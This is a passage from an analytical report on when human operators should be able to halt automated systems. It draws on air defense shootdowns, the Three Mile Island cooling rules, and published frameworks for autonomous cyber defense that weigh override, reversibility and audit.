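The formula also assumes that somebody compares p with the threshold. Bode and Watts doubt that operators can do this. After cataloging 28 air defense systems and studying several shootdowns in detail, they concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do while the machine works correctly, but must recognize its rare errors and correct them within seconds.

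Five close-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to firing at it. A person can abort the firing but has almost no time to find out whether there is a reason to.

Bode and Watts identify three things an operator needs besides the power to abort: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, a sound picture of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's judgment. The Patriot crews lacked all three. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. On the Vincennes, the machine's data were correct, but the crew didn't use them. Training operators to trust the computer less would have helped the Tornado's crew but might have made a mistake like the one on the Vincennes more likely.

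Bode and Watts chose cases in which supervision had failed, so their study can't show how often it works. The Iron Dome crew that destroyed an interceptor just before it reached an Israeli F-15 did what Bode and Watts consider so difficult. So did the Patriot crew in Iraq whose officers stopped to examine the flight data of Nathan White's squadron commander. But the track looked wrong to both crews while they still had time, so these successes are consistent with the three conditions.

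Better sensors can make the conditions easier to meet. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says in a passage quoted by Bode and Watts that an infrared camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone when radar alone may not. Thales has an interest in saying so, but the principle is sound because the camera's errors don't depend on the radar's. In the formula for waiting, such a camera raises c, so a short pause is worthwhile more often.

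Where an operator can't meet the conditions, changing who may halt a single engagement will have little effect in either direction.

### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with the systems that cool a reactor in an emergency. These systems start automatically, and an operator who wrongly stops them can destroy the plant, so engineers wanted them to be hard to interrupt. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a protective function under a 1971 engineering standard included both "initiation and completion" of the action. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, extended the idea to emergency actions that operators start by hand, which were to run to completion once begun.

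These principles did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After a pump failure, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still needed cooling. A relief valve had stuck open, and water was escaping as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated the valve was closed. They also showed a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, so operators assumed the fuel was under water, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

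Emergency injection had started automatically after about two minutes. Operators switched off one pump at about four and a half minutes and another at about ten and a half, because they feared the pressurizer would fill completely. They soon restarted a pump but used injection only intermittently after that. The core began to overheat about two hours into the accident and partially melted. Studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

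In this report's terms, the operators had ordered a false halt, and they had done so in good faith because their instruments misled them. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) told plants with reactors of the same make to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. If low pressure had started the emergency injection, it had to stay on until one of two conditions held:

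- Both low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes.
- The injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water in the main pipes was at least 50 degrees below its boiling point at that pressure. If operators then stopped the pumps and could not keep that margin, they had to start them again.

The NRC made the halt depend on measurements rather than on a second signature or a more senior officer's approval, and it told operators not to rely on the pressurizer level alone. An air defense could similarly require, for instance, that two independent sensors identify a target as friendly before a crew may stop firing at it. The NRC's rule for restarting the pumps is also useful because it specified in advance when operators had to reverse a halt.

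The comparison has limits, because pumping unnecessary water into a healthy reactor can damage equipment but rarely kills anyone. W is therefore close to zero, so the break-even point is too, and a halt is almost never worth the risk. An air defense is in a similar position only where there is nothing but hostile weapons to hit. Near an airport, a missile crew following the reactor rule would have kept firing until it could prove that the target was harmless.

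Operators at Three Mile Island also had more than an hour to recover from their mistake, while a missile crew has seconds. A rule that requires 20 minutes of stable readings can work for a reactor's cooling water, but a missile defense would need conditions that a computer can check almost instantly. There was also no enemy trying to falsify the readings at Three Mile Island.

### When there is no time to review

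*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers another way to decide how much a machine may do alone, in this case software that detects and blocks cyberattacks. It compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person would need to review it. If there is too little time, asking for approval of each action is pointless. The remaining choices are to let the software act within limits that an accountable person has set beforehand, with a human veto and later checks on a sample of its actions, or not to automate the action at all.

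Ghanem's rules require more than a lack of time. The action must also be reversible, or there must be an independent way to check whether it is correct. He calls reversibility the most important criterion. Blocking a suspicious computer for ten minutes is reversible, but shooting down an aircraft is not, so an air defense would have to qualify through independent checking. A second radar could confirm the path of a rocket falling toward Tel Aviv, so firing at it might qualify. The operator who fired at Flight 752 had lost contact with the people who knew the civilian traffic, so that shot would not have qualified.

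Ghanem's evidence comes from software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fully automated systems found 54 of 63 deliberately planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. Operators can withdraw a bad patch, but actions by physical systems often can't be undone, and Ghanem accepts that those systems would need separate treatment.

When an action fails Ghanem's tests, the machine may not take it if it falls outside the agreed limits and can't wait. He therefore treats inaction as safer than a risky action. This is a problem for missile defense, where inaction against a real target is a false halt that may kill L people. His rules help decide when a machine's judgment deserves trust, but the break-even formula is still needed to decide what the machine should do when its judgment doesn't deserve trust.

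Ghanem also proposes a test of whether an operator provides a second opinion. He compares how often a reviewer misses a machine's own errors with how often they miss errors from elsewhere. Suppose Patriot operators overlook 10 percent of mislabeled aircraft when they judge the raw track, but 80 percent after the computer has displayed its label. The ratio would be eight, and a halt that depends on those operators would prevent far fewer wrongful engagements than their accuracy on the raw track suggests. An army could measure this in a simulator, and could ask operators to make their own judgment before they see the computer's.

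In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score systems from 0 to 1 on how well people can understand, predict, override, and later audit them, and on whether people have time to intervene. The ability to override a system counts for 30 percent of the score, more than any other factor. A defensive system that nobody can interrupt could therefore score at most 0.70, below the 0.875 needed to pass when a target has an 85 percent chance of being civilian.

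Nayak and colleagues recognize that many cyber defenses lack an override by design, because their value lies in acting faster than people. They leave open whether these systems deserve their low score, since nobody can stop them when they make a mistake, or whether defensive systems need a separate standard that puts less weight on override and more on prediction and audit.

Whether a defense passes overall depends on the weights. If override's weight were cut by 20 points to 10 percent, and those points went to prediction and audit, a defense with no override and perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.90. The passing mark, recalculated by the same formula, would be about 0.86. The defense would pass overall but still fail a separate check that Nayak and colleagues apply to each dimension. They call their numbers illustrative, and no data yet support one set of weights over another.

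For weapons, predicting what a system will do is a better substitute for an override than auditing what it did. An audit can correct a Patriot's criteria before the next raid, but it comes too late for aircraft the battery has already hit. If designers can predict that a defense will fire only at objects moving in ways no crewed aircraft can, W is small and an override matters less. If Hawley is right that the Patriot fired at a false track, the loss of White's F/A-18 shows that a pilot can die when such a prediction is wrong.
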